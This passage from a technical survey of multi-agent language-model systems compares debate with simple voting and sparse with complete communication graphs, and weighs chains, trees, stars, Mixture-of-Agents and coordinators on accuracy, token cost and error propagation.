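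Scripted peers are more uniform than agents in a real debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran real debates with ten line-ups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each line-up debated 100 questions from each of three benchmarks for two rounds, with five random seeds. They compared the vote after debate with a vote on the first answers. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, although many of the differences are small enough to be noise. All ten line-ups lost accuracy on everyday-knowledge questions, by 0.8 to 8.0 points, while six of the ten gained on school mathematics. The largest loss was on exam questions, where the accuracy of one Llama agent with two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%.

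An agent in these debates was most likely to drop a right answer when neither of the other two shared it. This is consistent with conformity, but a question that only one agent answers correctly is also more likely to be hard, so that agent may have been guessing. Telling the agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff did not make them drop fewer right answers.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang et al., 2025) used a language model to score how far each debater merely echoed the others. On everyday-knowledge questions, this score correlated at 0.90 across settings with the rate at which agents abandoned right answers. Part of this correlation is built in, because the scoring model was told to look for signs that an agent had changed its response to match others. The paper also varied agreeableness by prompt, in eight steps from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Accuracy for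 pairs of Qwen3-32B agents ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% over 45 combinations, and was lowest with two peacemakers. The best combinations usually mixed the two characters.

### Does debate add anything to the vote?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that most of the gain credited to debate comes from the vote. They compared single agents, votes among five agents that had not read one another's answers, and several forms of debate on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 72.1% for a single agent, 76.9% for the vote and 73.8% for the best form of debate. With Llama 3.1-8B, they were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

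Qwen's averages depend heavily on one arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99% and the debate scored 76%. Without that benchmark, the two are nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points. With or without the benchmark, the extra rounds of reading gave no clear improvement over the vote.

To explain this, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as something like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After reading its neighbours' answers, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

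Suppose an agent working on the chest problem has 6 balls for 595, the right answer, and 4 for 560, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads five answers from agents with the same belief, and on average three of them are right. Its expected belief afterwards is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.6. In a particular debate, its belief might rise to 0.73 if all five answers are 595, or fall to 0.4 if all five are 560, but these movements balance out over many debates. The agent's belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value.

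The theorem applies to each agent's own belief, but a vote among the agents can still become less accurate. All five agents in the example read the same five answers, which makes them more likely to be right or wrong together. Their vote is right 68.3% of the time before the round and 67.5% after it. The loss is larger if the urns start with fewer balls, because each answer then changes an agent's belief more. If the agents always end up giving the same answer, their vote is right 60% of the time, the same as one agent alone. Debate can therefore remove the benefit of voting without making any agent less accurate.

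The proof assumes first that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, which holds for identical agents on a complete graph. Choi and colleagues also prove a version for non-identical agents, which tracks a measure of the whole group instead of each agent's belief. The second assumption, that a right answer carries no more weight than a wrong one, is more questionable. An agent that can check an argument would give more weight to a valid calculation than to a faulty one, so its belief in the right answer would tend to rise.

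Replies to the paper mostly change the second assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents weight answers by stated confidence and that confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) has each agent critique what it has read and trains models so that these critiques favour correct answers. An earlier proof by Hu and others (2025) shows that debate beats a vote under certain conditions, including that an agent has proposed a response strongly consistent with the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this proof alongside Choi's. These results are compatible with the theorem because they describe what a debate must have to improve on a vote, which an ordinary debate may lack.

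The measurements are mixed as well. Choi and colleagues found that individual agents' average accuracy stayed essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that some debates depart from this neutral pattern, and that debate helps more when the first proposals more often include a right answer that the vote misses. Choi and colleagues also used the answer key to freeze each agent's answer as soon as it was right. This raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%, because agents had often found the right answer and then abandoned it.

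### A procedure for detecting it

Convergence alone cannot reveal these losses, but a designer who has some questions with known answers can measure them in five steps.

1. Save every agent's first answer, before it has read anyone.
2. As a control, ask the same agents to reconsider without reading anyone.
3. Run the debate from the saved answers, and count the changes from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another.
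4. Compare the final vote with a vote on the first answers and with a vote on the control's answers.
5. After each round, record how many different answers remain, and note the convergence time.

Here is an invented example with five agents and four questions:

| Question | Agents right at first | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Agents right at the end | First vote | Final vote |
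|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | right | right |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | right | right |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| Total | 9 of 20 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 10 of 20 | 3 right | 2 right |

All four debates ended in unanimity. The agents changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which raised individual accuracy from 45% to 50%, but the group got two questions right instead of three. The corrections were on questions A and B, where the majority vote was already right, while the three answers that changed from right to wrong overturned a correct majority on C.

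The changes need to be compared as rates. The agents changed 3 of 9 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 4 of 11 wrong answers. No agent had a right answer to pass on for question D, and without that question the agents corrected 4 of 6 wrong answers. When most agents start out right, raw counts make debate look worse because there are more right answers to lose. This may be one reason why Wynn and colleagues, who counted changes on all questions, found more right answers lost than wrong ones corrected, while Hao and colleagues found the reverse. Hao and colleagues looked only at disputed questions, on which 37% of first answers were right. After adjusting for how many peers supported an agent's first answer, they found that wrong agents with a right peer adopted a peer's right answer 8.75 percentage points more often than right agents adopted a wrong one.

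The control matters because agents change their answers even without seeing their peers' answers. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, 37% of answers to disputed questions changed when the agents merely reconsidered. Of the answers that stayed the same in this control, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agents saw what their peers had chosen. Of these 960 changes, 295 were from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Each model needs its own control, because the share of answers that changed without the agents seeing their peers' answers ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

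The control is also needed to judge how debate affects the vote. Over all 4,900 questions, a vote on the first answers was right 76.2% of the time, and a vote after debate was right 77.35% of the time, a gain of 1.1 points. A vote after reconsidering alone was also right 77.35% of the time, and debate used 57% more text. The totals were equal because, compared with the control, debate corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong.

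Yao and colleagues condense part of the table into one number, the disagreement collapse rate. They take the questions on which the agents first disagreed and at least one was right, and calculate the share that did not end with all agents agreeing on the right answer. In the example above, the rate is one in three, because only C failed among A, B and C. They report rates from 27% for three mixed agents on exam questions to 86% for two Llama agents on everyday knowledge. The name is a little misleading, because a debate also counts as collapsed if the agents still disagree at the end, even when the majority is right. A high rate can therefore mean either that the agents gave in too soon or that they never agreed.

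For multiple-choice questions, counting the different answers that remain is an adequate measure of diversity. Free text needs a measure of similarity. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can then average the distances between all pairs of texts, or between each text and the group's mean. Another option is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023 and which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Put the similarities between n texts into a table, divide every entry by n, and find the table's eigenvalues λ. The score is

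exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score is 1 for six identical texts and 6 for six texts with nothing in common. If the texts form two groups of three, identical within each group and unrelated across groups, the eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/2 and the score is 2. With groups of four and two, the score is 1.9.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong et al., 2026) compared these measures with the judgement of five experts, who judged which of two sets of research proposals was more diverse. The Vendi score agreed with the experts in 87% of cases, and the two distance measures in 81% and 82%. Such measures are harder to apply to debates about a single answer. Two solutions to the chest problem that differ only in one subtraction have almost the same text but reach different totals, and two differently worded solutions may both reach 595, so it is safer to track the answers and the wording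 separately.

Diversity also falls when debate succeeds, as on questions A and B, and a short convergence time may only mean that the question was easy. Both measures can be used to find the round in which a group stopped considering alternatives, but not to tell whether it was right to stop.

The agents' own reports are a poor substitute for these records. Hu and Qu found that models that switched to a wrong answer were usually confident in it, and that their explanations rarely mentioned the text that had caused the switch. Weng and colleagues asked two models about cases in which they had conformed. Llama 3-70B's answers acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B's did in only 7 of 260.

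Once a system is in use, nobody has an answer key, so most of the table can't be used. Hao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from the first answers which agents would adopt a peer's answer. The model predicted adoption fairly well but could not distinguish good adoptions from bad ones. Urging the likeliest adopters to think independently reduced both kinds, with no detectable change in accuracy. A designer can still store the first vote and compare it with the final one. If they differ, the question is worth sending to a person or a program that can check the answer. This catches cases like C, but not D, where the vote was wrong from the start.

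## Choosing how many agents each agent reads

If each of n agents reads k others, the group reads nk messages per round. On a complete graph k is n − 1, so six agents read 30 messages and twelve agents read 132. On a ring k is 2, so the same groups read 12 and 24. The number of messages read on a complete graph therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) measured this growth in tokens, the words and word fragments that providers charge for. On school mathematics problems, fully connected debate used 6,200 tokens per question with four agents and 58,400 with twelve.

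Letting each agent read only two or three others avoids most of this growth. Experiments so far suggest that the group usually loses little accuracy, though most are too small to detect a difference of two or three points.

### What fewer messages save

Replacing a complete graph of six agents with a ring removes 60% of the messages. When Li and colleagues did this on algebra problems from the MATH benchmark, input tokens fell by only 41.5%, because the program still sends instructions with the peers' answers and repeats the question in every round.

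Let F be the length of this fixed text and m the length of one peer's answer. An agent that reads k peers takes in F + km tokens per round, so going from five peers to two saves 3m out of F + 5m. A saving of 41.5% implies that F is about 2.2m. With that value, the formula predicts savings of 14% for four peers and 28% for three. Li and colleagues measured 14.6% and 29.2%.

Removing edges saves a smaller share of the input tokens when the fixed text is longer. On mathematics questions with pictures, the ring saved 33.1% of the input tokens, or 40.6% not counting the tokens for the pictures.

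Reading fewer peers reduces tokens by a smaller proportion than messages, because agents write an answer however many peers they read. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) counted input and output tokens for ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B working on hard arithmetic problems. The debates took 8,251 tokens per question when each agent read two randomly chosen peers, 11,134 when each read four, and 18,240 when each read nine. The total was roughly linear, at about 5,400 tokens plus 1,430 for each peer that an agent read. The 5,400 nearly matches the 5,396 tokens used when the agents revised their answers without reading any peers. Going from nine peers to two removed 78% of the messages but 55% of the tokens.

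### Six agents at four densities

Li and colleagues were the first to systematically test density in multi-agent debate. They used six agents and had each one read five, four, three or two of the others. They tested mathematics and preference labelling, in which the agents read two conversations with a chatbot and decide which one people rated more helpful or less harmful. They used 100 questions for each test with an OpenAI model and 500 for each test with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. To reduce chance variation, they generated the agents' first answers once and started the debates at every density from those answers.

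| Task and model | Self-consistency | Density 1 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 (ring) | Input tokens saved by the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (MATH), GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 41.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 43.6% |
| Mathematics with pictures, GPT-4o | 53.0 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 33.1% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 50.0% |
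| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 53.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 53.3% |
| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 52.2% |

(The middle columns give accuracy in per cent.)

The ring did at least as well as the complete graph in all seven rows. Li and colleagues conclude that sparse debate matches or beats full debate while using much less compute. The compute savings are well supported, but the claim that sparse debate is more accurate is weaker.

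Accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with density. On MATH, it rises from 64.0 to 67.5, falls to 63.0 and rises again to 66.0 as the researchers remove edges. A density of 3/5 gives the lowest accuracy in five of the seven rows, below the densities on either side of it. If density itself had a strong effect, accuracy would probably follow a slope or have a single peak rather than dip in the middle.

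Chance could produce this pattern. When a group has a true accuracy p, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 64% and 100 questions, that is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.048

So a different set of 100 questions would typically have changed the score by about 5 points. The paper's error margins for the MATH debates are only 1.4 to 2.3 points, apparently because they measure only the variation between repeated debates on the same questions.

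A comparison between two densities is more precise than this, because both groups answer the same questions and a hard set lowers both scores. Only the questions that one group gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. Suppose there are 10 such questions among 100. If neither graph is better, each of the 10 is a coin toss, and the gap has a standard error of √10/100, or 3.2 points. The ring's 2-point lead on MATH could then mean that it was right on six of the ten. A designer would need about 1,000 questions to reduce the standard error to 1 point, so that a 2-point gap would stand out. If each graph had its own set of questions, the designer would need about 4,600 for each.

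Some additional experiments by Li and colleagues also suggest that the odd results at 3/5 are noise. When they reran the picture questions with less randomness in the model's choice of words, the score at that density rose from 55.4% to 57.4%, level with the score at 4/5. On GSM8K, 3/5 had the best score, 86.5%, when the graph was fixed. But when each agent saw each peer's answer with a probability of 3/5, the score was 83.5%, the lowest of the four densities.

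The ring beat the complete graph in six comparisons and tied it in one, a result that is harder to dismiss. The seven tests are not fully independent, because two models labelled the same kinds of conversation. Still, the results make a large loss from sparse reading unlikely for these models and tasks.

### Two explanations for sparse debate

Li and colleagues' first explanation is that additional peer answers help on easy questions and mislead on hard ones. This might happen because reading more peers strengthens whatever the group already tends to believe. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each peer is independently right 70% of the time. The majority is right 78% of the time among three peers and 84% among five. If each peer is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 35% and 32%. But a final vote also strengthens the group's existing tendency, whatever the graph, so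 this alone doesn't explain why a sparse group should vote better.

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues gave a single agent two to five prepared peer answers and varied how many were right. More answers raised the agent's accuracy when most were right and lowered it when most were wrong. They used only three GSM8K questions, with 100 runs of each.

This explanation predicts that sparse graphs do better on hard questions and complete graphs on easy ones. Choi and colleagues found the reverse, if whole benchmarks are classed as easy or hard. Formal logic exam questions were hard for single agents, which were right 49% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B and 38% with Llama 3.1-8B. Yet the complete graph beat the sparse one on them by 4 to 8 points with both models, after two, three and five rounds. On arithmetic, where a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, the sparse graph won by 8 to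 14 points. Each benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, though, so these results do not refute the explanation for individual questions.

The second explanation is that sparse groups debate longer before they agree. Li and colleagues found that all six agents took more rounds to reach the same answer at lower densities, as the averaging model also predicts. Once the agents had all agreed, they rarely changed their answer, so groups that agreed early gained little from further debate.

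Longer debates are often no more accurate than short ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, ran debates among eight copies of GPT-4o-mini in which each agent read two randomly chosen peers. Averaged over five benchmarks, the vote was right 77.3% of the time after two rounds and 76.9% after thirteen. The short debates used 12,400 tokens per question and the long ones 57,400. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, the short debates scored higher on all three benchmarks tested. With GPT-4.1, however, stopping the debate early lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 96.0% to 91.3%.

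### Planting one error or one right answer

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how density affects individual messages, which overall scores do not show. They changed one agent's output and tracked the effect on the group's answer. They gave six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, then selected 500 that the group had answered correctly and 500 that it had answered wrongly.

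For the first set, they changed one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer. For the second, they put the right answer into one agent's prompt. Each time, they checked whether the group's final answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They repeated this on a chain, a full graph, and graphs in between, which they made by adding or removing edges at random.

Their measure for a single agent, the counterfactual agent propagation effect (CAPE), is 1 if the change to agent i reverses the correctness of the final answer and 0 if it does not. Their measure for a whole graph, the total counterfactual topology effect (TCTE), is a weighted average over the N agents:

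TCTE = (1/N) Σ_i CAPE_i / √d_i

Here d_i is the degree of agent i. A high value means that single agents can easily change the outcome, for better or worse.

When one agent gave a wrong answer, the measure was up to 19% lower on the chain than on the full graph. It was 10.5% higher on the full graph than on the chain when one agent had the right answer. Dense graphs therefore spread both errors and insights. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest at intermediate densities, and they then built a method that learns a graph for each question.

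Weighting by degree makes these effects look smaller than they are. Suppose that changing an agent reverses the outcome for three of the six agents. On the full graph every degree is 5, so TCTE is 0.5/√5, or 0.22. On a chain the two end agents have degree 1 and the other four have degree 2. If one of the influential agents is at an end and the other two are in the middle, TCTE is 0.40, almost twice as high for the same share of influential agents.

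If we assume that all agents in a graph are equally influential and that both percentages are relative changes, we can roughly undo the weighting. By this estimate, a planted error reversed the group's answer about 2.2 times as often on the full graph as on the chain, and a planted right answer did so about twice as often. Dividing by the square root of the degree is reasonable for comparing the influence of each connection, but a designer who wants to know how often one bad agent will spoil the result needs the unweighted share.

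With the weighting removed, density has nearly the same effect on errors as on insights, so most of the gap between the reported 19% for errors and 10.5% for insights comes from the weighting. Whether a dense graph improves accuracy depends on how often stray errors and stray insights arise. A group that is usually right has more to lose from the errors than to gain from the insights, while the opposite holds for a group that is usually wrong but often has one member who knows the answer.

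The best density in this experiment does not carry over directly to debates on a ring or a complete graph. Shen and colleagues use graphs without loops, in which agents answer in sequence and read only those before them. Their full graph has 15 one-way edges, so an agent reads 2.5 others on average, about as many as on Li's ring. At an intermediate density, most agents read only one or two others.

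### Later comparisons of sparse and complete graphs

Several later experiments let one compare the two kinds of graph with each other and with agents that read nobody.

| Experiment | Agents | No reading | Sparse graph | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average of the seven tests above | 6 | 62.8 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 5 | 76.9 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
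| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B, seven benchmarks | 5 | 72.4 | 69.9 | 69.3 |
| Gou and Liu, GPT-3.5, three benchmarks | 6 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna, Qwen2.5-7B, hard arithmetic | 10 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna, Qwen2.5-7B, hard exam questions | 10 | 66.7 | 60.7 | 60.7 |

(Figures are accuracy in per cent. The rows for Choi and colleagues give debates of two rounds. "No reading" is a vote on independent answers, except in the last two rows, where the agents first revised their own answers.)

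The sparse graph is ahead in three rows, the complete graph is ahead in two, and they tie in one. No gap exceeds 2 points. Whether agents read anyone at all usually made a larger difference, and reading lowered accuracy in four of the six rows. In the rows where reading helped, the agents that read no one had only one attempt, so part of the gain may come from trying again.

Gou and Liu offer the clearest evidence for the complete graph. Like Li and colleagues, they used six GPT-3.5 agents, and they tested 300 questions per benchmark. The ring scored 1.9 points lower than the complete graph on GSM8K, where Li and colleagues had found a tie, and 1.5 and 2.5 points lower on two other benchmarks. But the token counts suggest that the two setups differed in more than density. The ring passes 60% fewer messages per round, so it would have used at most 60% fewer tokens if messages and debates had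 been equally long. On GSM8K it used 72% fewer. The fully connected agents must have exchanged longer messages or debated for more rounds, and either could have affected their accuracy.

Gou and Liu also varied the number of peers in their own method, which picks peers by estimated reliability and disagreement. Average accuracy was 81.4% with one peer, 82.7% with two and 83.0% with three. Adding the third peer raised accuracy by 0.3 points and the token count by 32%.

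Bertalanič and Fortuna show that a sparse graph can preserve right answers even when it doesn't improve the vote. On the hard exam questions, when each agent read nine peers instead of two, the share of agents giving the group's most common answer rose from 82% to 90%, while the share of questions on which at least one agent still had the right answer fell from 83% to 74%. The vote was right 60.7% of the time in both cases because the additional right answers in the sparse groups remained in the minority. A group that can check its answers, for instance by running a program's tests, could use those minority answers.

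All these direct comparisons used models from 2024 or earlier, even where the paper is from 2026. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also used a 2024 model, GPT-4o-mini, and found nearly equal accuracy on complete, ring and random graphs of eight agents. The 2026 debates with GPT-5.6 Luna did not include a complete graph.

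*SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence from more recent models. It compared four ways of limiting messages among six agents, using questions on which the agents had initially disagreed. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on olympiad mathematics, the method that sent the fewest messages averaged 5.6 per question and scored 42.8%. The other three averaged 17.5, 19.4 and 22.8 messages and scored 38.7%, 41.8% and 42.1%, respectively. Two rounds on a complete graph would take 60 messages. All four methods beat a vote without debate, which scored 36.7%, but sending more messages did not reliably raise accuracy. The method with the fewest messages chose them by how well agents' answers had survived earlier challenges, so its success does not mean that six messages chosen another way would work as well.

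*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tasks that require tools and many steps. Fully connected groups scored 74.5% above a single agent on financial analysis and 41.5% below it on planning in Minecraft. Groups without communication did worse on both tasks, at 57% above and 70% below the single agent, but they were a weak comparison because the program joined their outputs together without a vote. These results suggest that the task can matter far more than density, though the experiments did not include sparse graphs. Dhayalkar found that connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final outcome in simulations fitted to eight small models.

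Across models and group sizes, sparse graphs have thus used fewer tokens than complete ones, but neither type has been consistently more accurate.

### Picking a starting density

A designer can begin with agents that don't read each other's answers. Each agent answers, revises its own answer once or twice, and votes. The accuracy of this vote is the baseline for judging any exchange of messages, and this setup uses less compute than any communication graph with the same number of rounds.

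If that accuracy is not good enough, a reasonable next setting for groups of up to about ten is two peers per agent and two rounds. After two rounds on a ring of six, each agent still has no information about the agent opposite it, which helps preserve alternatives. With two peers per agent, a group of n agents has a density of 2/(n − 1), which is 2/5 for six agents and 2/9 for ten. Fixing the number of peers is better than fixing the density, because at a fixed density each agent has to read more as the group grows.

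A designer can use the formula for input tokens to check whether adjusting density is worthwhile. Suppose six agents debate for two rounds, with 600 tokens of fixed text and 250 tokens per peer answer. The revisions take 12 × (600 + 5 × 250) = 22,200 input tokens on a complete graph and 13,200 when each agent reads two peers, a saving of 41%. If every agent also has to reread a 5,000-token document, the totals rise to 82,200 and 73,200, a saving of only 11%. The designer would then save more by cutting a round or shortening the document.

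When agents differ in ability, it may help to have more agents read the stronger ones. Li and colleagues placed one GPT-3.5 agent among five weaker Mistral agents in a star network and had them label conversations for harmlessness. Accuracy was 67.0% with the stronger agent at the hub, where its answers reached all the others in one round, and 65.8% with it at the edge, where they took two. The difference is small, but letting every agent read the one with the best record is easy to try, though that agent's errors then also reach every other agent directly.

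The designer can then compare two peers with all peers on questions with known answers, looking mainly at those on which the first answers differed. If one or two agents often have the right answer and the others never read it, the group may benefit from more connections. If wrong agents often persuade a correct majority, it probably needs fewer. If the two settings give different results on a tenth of the questions, the designer needs about 1,000 questions to distinguish a 2-point gap in accuracy from chance. With only 100 questions, the designer should keep two peers, which takes less compute, unless reading all peers improves accuracy by more than 6 points.

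## Choosing between chains, trees, layers and a central coordinator

A chain, a tree or a star can each join seven agents with six connections. All three have the same density, and agents pass on the same number of answers, but the layouts differ in speed and in how much harm one agent can do. Unlike a debate, they usually end with one agent writing the final result, and no vote follows that could overrule it.

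### One wrong answer in four layouts

Suppose seven agents work on the chest problem, and one of them always writes 560, whatever it reads. The other six would each find the right answer, 595, if they worked alone. To isolate the effect of the layout, assume that any agent reading others' answers adopts the most common one and picks at random if there is a tie. This assumption is pessimistic because real agents can also redo the calculation.

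In a chain, each agent reads only the answer of the agent before it. If the fourth agent wrongly writes 560, the fifth never sees the correct answer, 595, that the first three found, and 560 is passed to the end. The same happens wherever in the chain the mistake occurs. The chain is also slow, because its seven agents must answer one at a time.

Checking helps more against early errors than late ones because more agents read them. If each reader has a 30% chance of noticing the mistake and restoring 595, an error by the first agent survives all six readers 12% of the time. An error by the sixth agent survives 70% of the time, and no agent checks the seventh's output. Errors would survive more often than this if the agents were copies of one model, because copies tend to overlook the same mistakes.

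A tree of seven agents needs three turns. Four workers answer independently, two supervisors each read two workers' answers, and a root agent reads the supervisors' answers. If one worker gives the wrong answer, 560, its supervisor receives one vote for each answer. If that supervisor picks 560, the root also receives a tie, even though three of the four workers were right, because each supervisor passes on only its chosen answer and not the vote count. The final answer is wrong a quarter of the time if a worker errs, half the time if a supervisor errs, and always if the root errs.

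In a star, six workers answer alone and the hub reads all of their answers. Here it sees five answers of 595 and one of 560, so it gets the problem right after two turns. If the hub errs, the result is wrong. Many hubs also speak first, to divide up the work or restate the task, and they can introduce an error then too. Suppose the hub mistakenly tells the workers that there are 35 fewer emeralds than twice the rubies. All six will calculate 560, and the hub will receive a unanimous wrong answer.

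A layered graph of seven agents can have rows of three, three and one. Each agent in the second row reads all three answers from the first, and the last agent reads all three from the second. A single wrong agent in either of the first two rows is outvoted. But if two agents in the first row write the wrong answer, 560, the whole second row adopts it because its agents all read the same three texts, and the last agent sees no disagreement. A hub with two wrong workers would still receive the correct answer, 595, from the other four.

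If the wrong agent is equally likely to be any of the seven, it spoils the result every time in the chain, 43% of the time in the tree, and 14% of the time in the star and the layered graph. The layered graph needs 12 readings to give the same protection that the star gives with six.

Agents in real systems pass on instructions, code and partial results, and each layout tends to lose different things. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares failures in 851 records of multi-agent runs. In layered pipelines, which include chains, agents disproportionately withheld information or ignored what they received. In systems with a hub, the typical failure was in checking, because the hub's criteria drifted away from what its workers were doing. These layouts came from different software frameworks, which could explain some of the contrast, but the paper reports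 a similar pattern in 408 runs where one program produced every layout.

### Mixture-of-Agents

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known layered design. In its standard form, six different open-weight models answer a user's request separately. Each of the six then reads all six answers and writes a new one. Finally, an aggregator model reads the six new answers and writes the reply. In the last two steps, the prompt instructs the model to combine the answers into a better one and warns that some may be biased or incorrect.

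The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each reply with GPT-4's and estimates the probability that the tested reply is better, correcting for length. Mixture-of-Agents scored 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. With Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator, the versions compare as follows.

| Version | Answers written | Answers read | Score |
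|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B alone | 1 | 0 | 43.9% |
| Six models, then the aggregator | 7 | 6 | 61.3% |
| Six models, the same six again, then the aggregator | 13 | 42 | 65.1% |

The middle version is a star, since one agent reads the outputs of six others that have not read each other's. This version accounts for most of the gain. The extra layer adds 3.8 points but requires seven times as many readings. It also delays the reply, which cannot begin until all the earlier layers have finished.

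With the same six models supplying answers in the two-layer version, the score ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on which of them acted as the aggregator and wrote the reply. WizardLM, the strongest of the six when working alone, reached only 52.9% as the aggregator, about what it scored by itself. The best model working alone may be poor at combining answers, so a designer should test candidates for the hub on that task.

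These scores measure which open-ended replies a GPT-4 judge prefers. They are weaker evidence about questions with one right answer, because combining wrong answers into a polished reply does not make them correct.

### Mixing models or sampling the best one

Wang, Wang and colleagues credited part of the gain to the variety of models. Six different models scored 61.3% in the two-layer version, compared with 56.7% for six answers from a single model. The single model was apparently Qwen1.5-110B, which has the same score in another table. That table also lists 63.8% for WizardLM in the same role, higher than the six-model mixture.

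In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared mixing answers from different models with sampling one model repeatedly. Six answers from WizardLM, combined by the same aggregator, scored 65.7%, against 59.1% for the six-model mixture. They then tried 13 mixtures of three smaller models, one strong in general knowledge, one in programming and one in mathematics. On each of the three benchmarks, six samples from the specialist for that subject beat all 13 mixtures.

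The specialist's advantage depends on knowing the subject in advance. When Li, Lin and colleagues pooled the benchmarks and had to choose one model for all of them, six samples from the best overall model averaged 59.7%. Two mixtures did only slightly better, at 59.9% and 60.0%. Mixing two models of nearly equal ability did not always help either. On general-knowledge questions, three answers each from Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B scored 70.7%, between six from Llama (71.3%) and six from Qwen (69.0%).

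Variety did help when the quality of the answers stayed the same. Across roughly 70 sets of answers per benchmark, final accuracy was predicted by both the models' average accuracy and the Vendi score of their answers, which measures variety. A typical difference in model accuracy mattered 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as a typical difference in variety. Adding a weaker model for variety therefore usually does more harm than good, at least when one aggregator has to sort the good answers from the bad.

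### Coordinators on tasks with many steps

A coordinator can do more than combine answers when a task takes many steps. It can divide the work, read the results and send agents back to fix something. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, compares this arrangement with three others and with a single agent:

- Three independent agents work without contact, and a program joins their outputs.
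- In the centralized system, a coordinator directs three agents for up to five rounds.
- In the decentralized system, three agents all read each other for three rounds.
- The hybrid system has a coordinator and also lets its workers exchange some messages.

The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. All systems were allowed the same total number of steps, so each agent in a group had fewer. The table shows how the share of tasks completed changed relative to a single agent.

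| Task | Completed by a single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% |

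(The last two rows rest on only 20 tasks per model and layout, so the small differences in them mean little.)

The coordinator did better than independent agents on five of the six benchmarks but worse than the decentralized group on four. It took 285% more turns than a single agent, while the decentralized group took 263% more. The hybrid took 515% more turns than a single agent, without a clear gain in success.

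The execution records suggest why the results depended so much on the task. In financial analysis, agents could search different sources at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a diorite wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The centralized group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a lookup takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages took up steps that a single agent would have used for the task.

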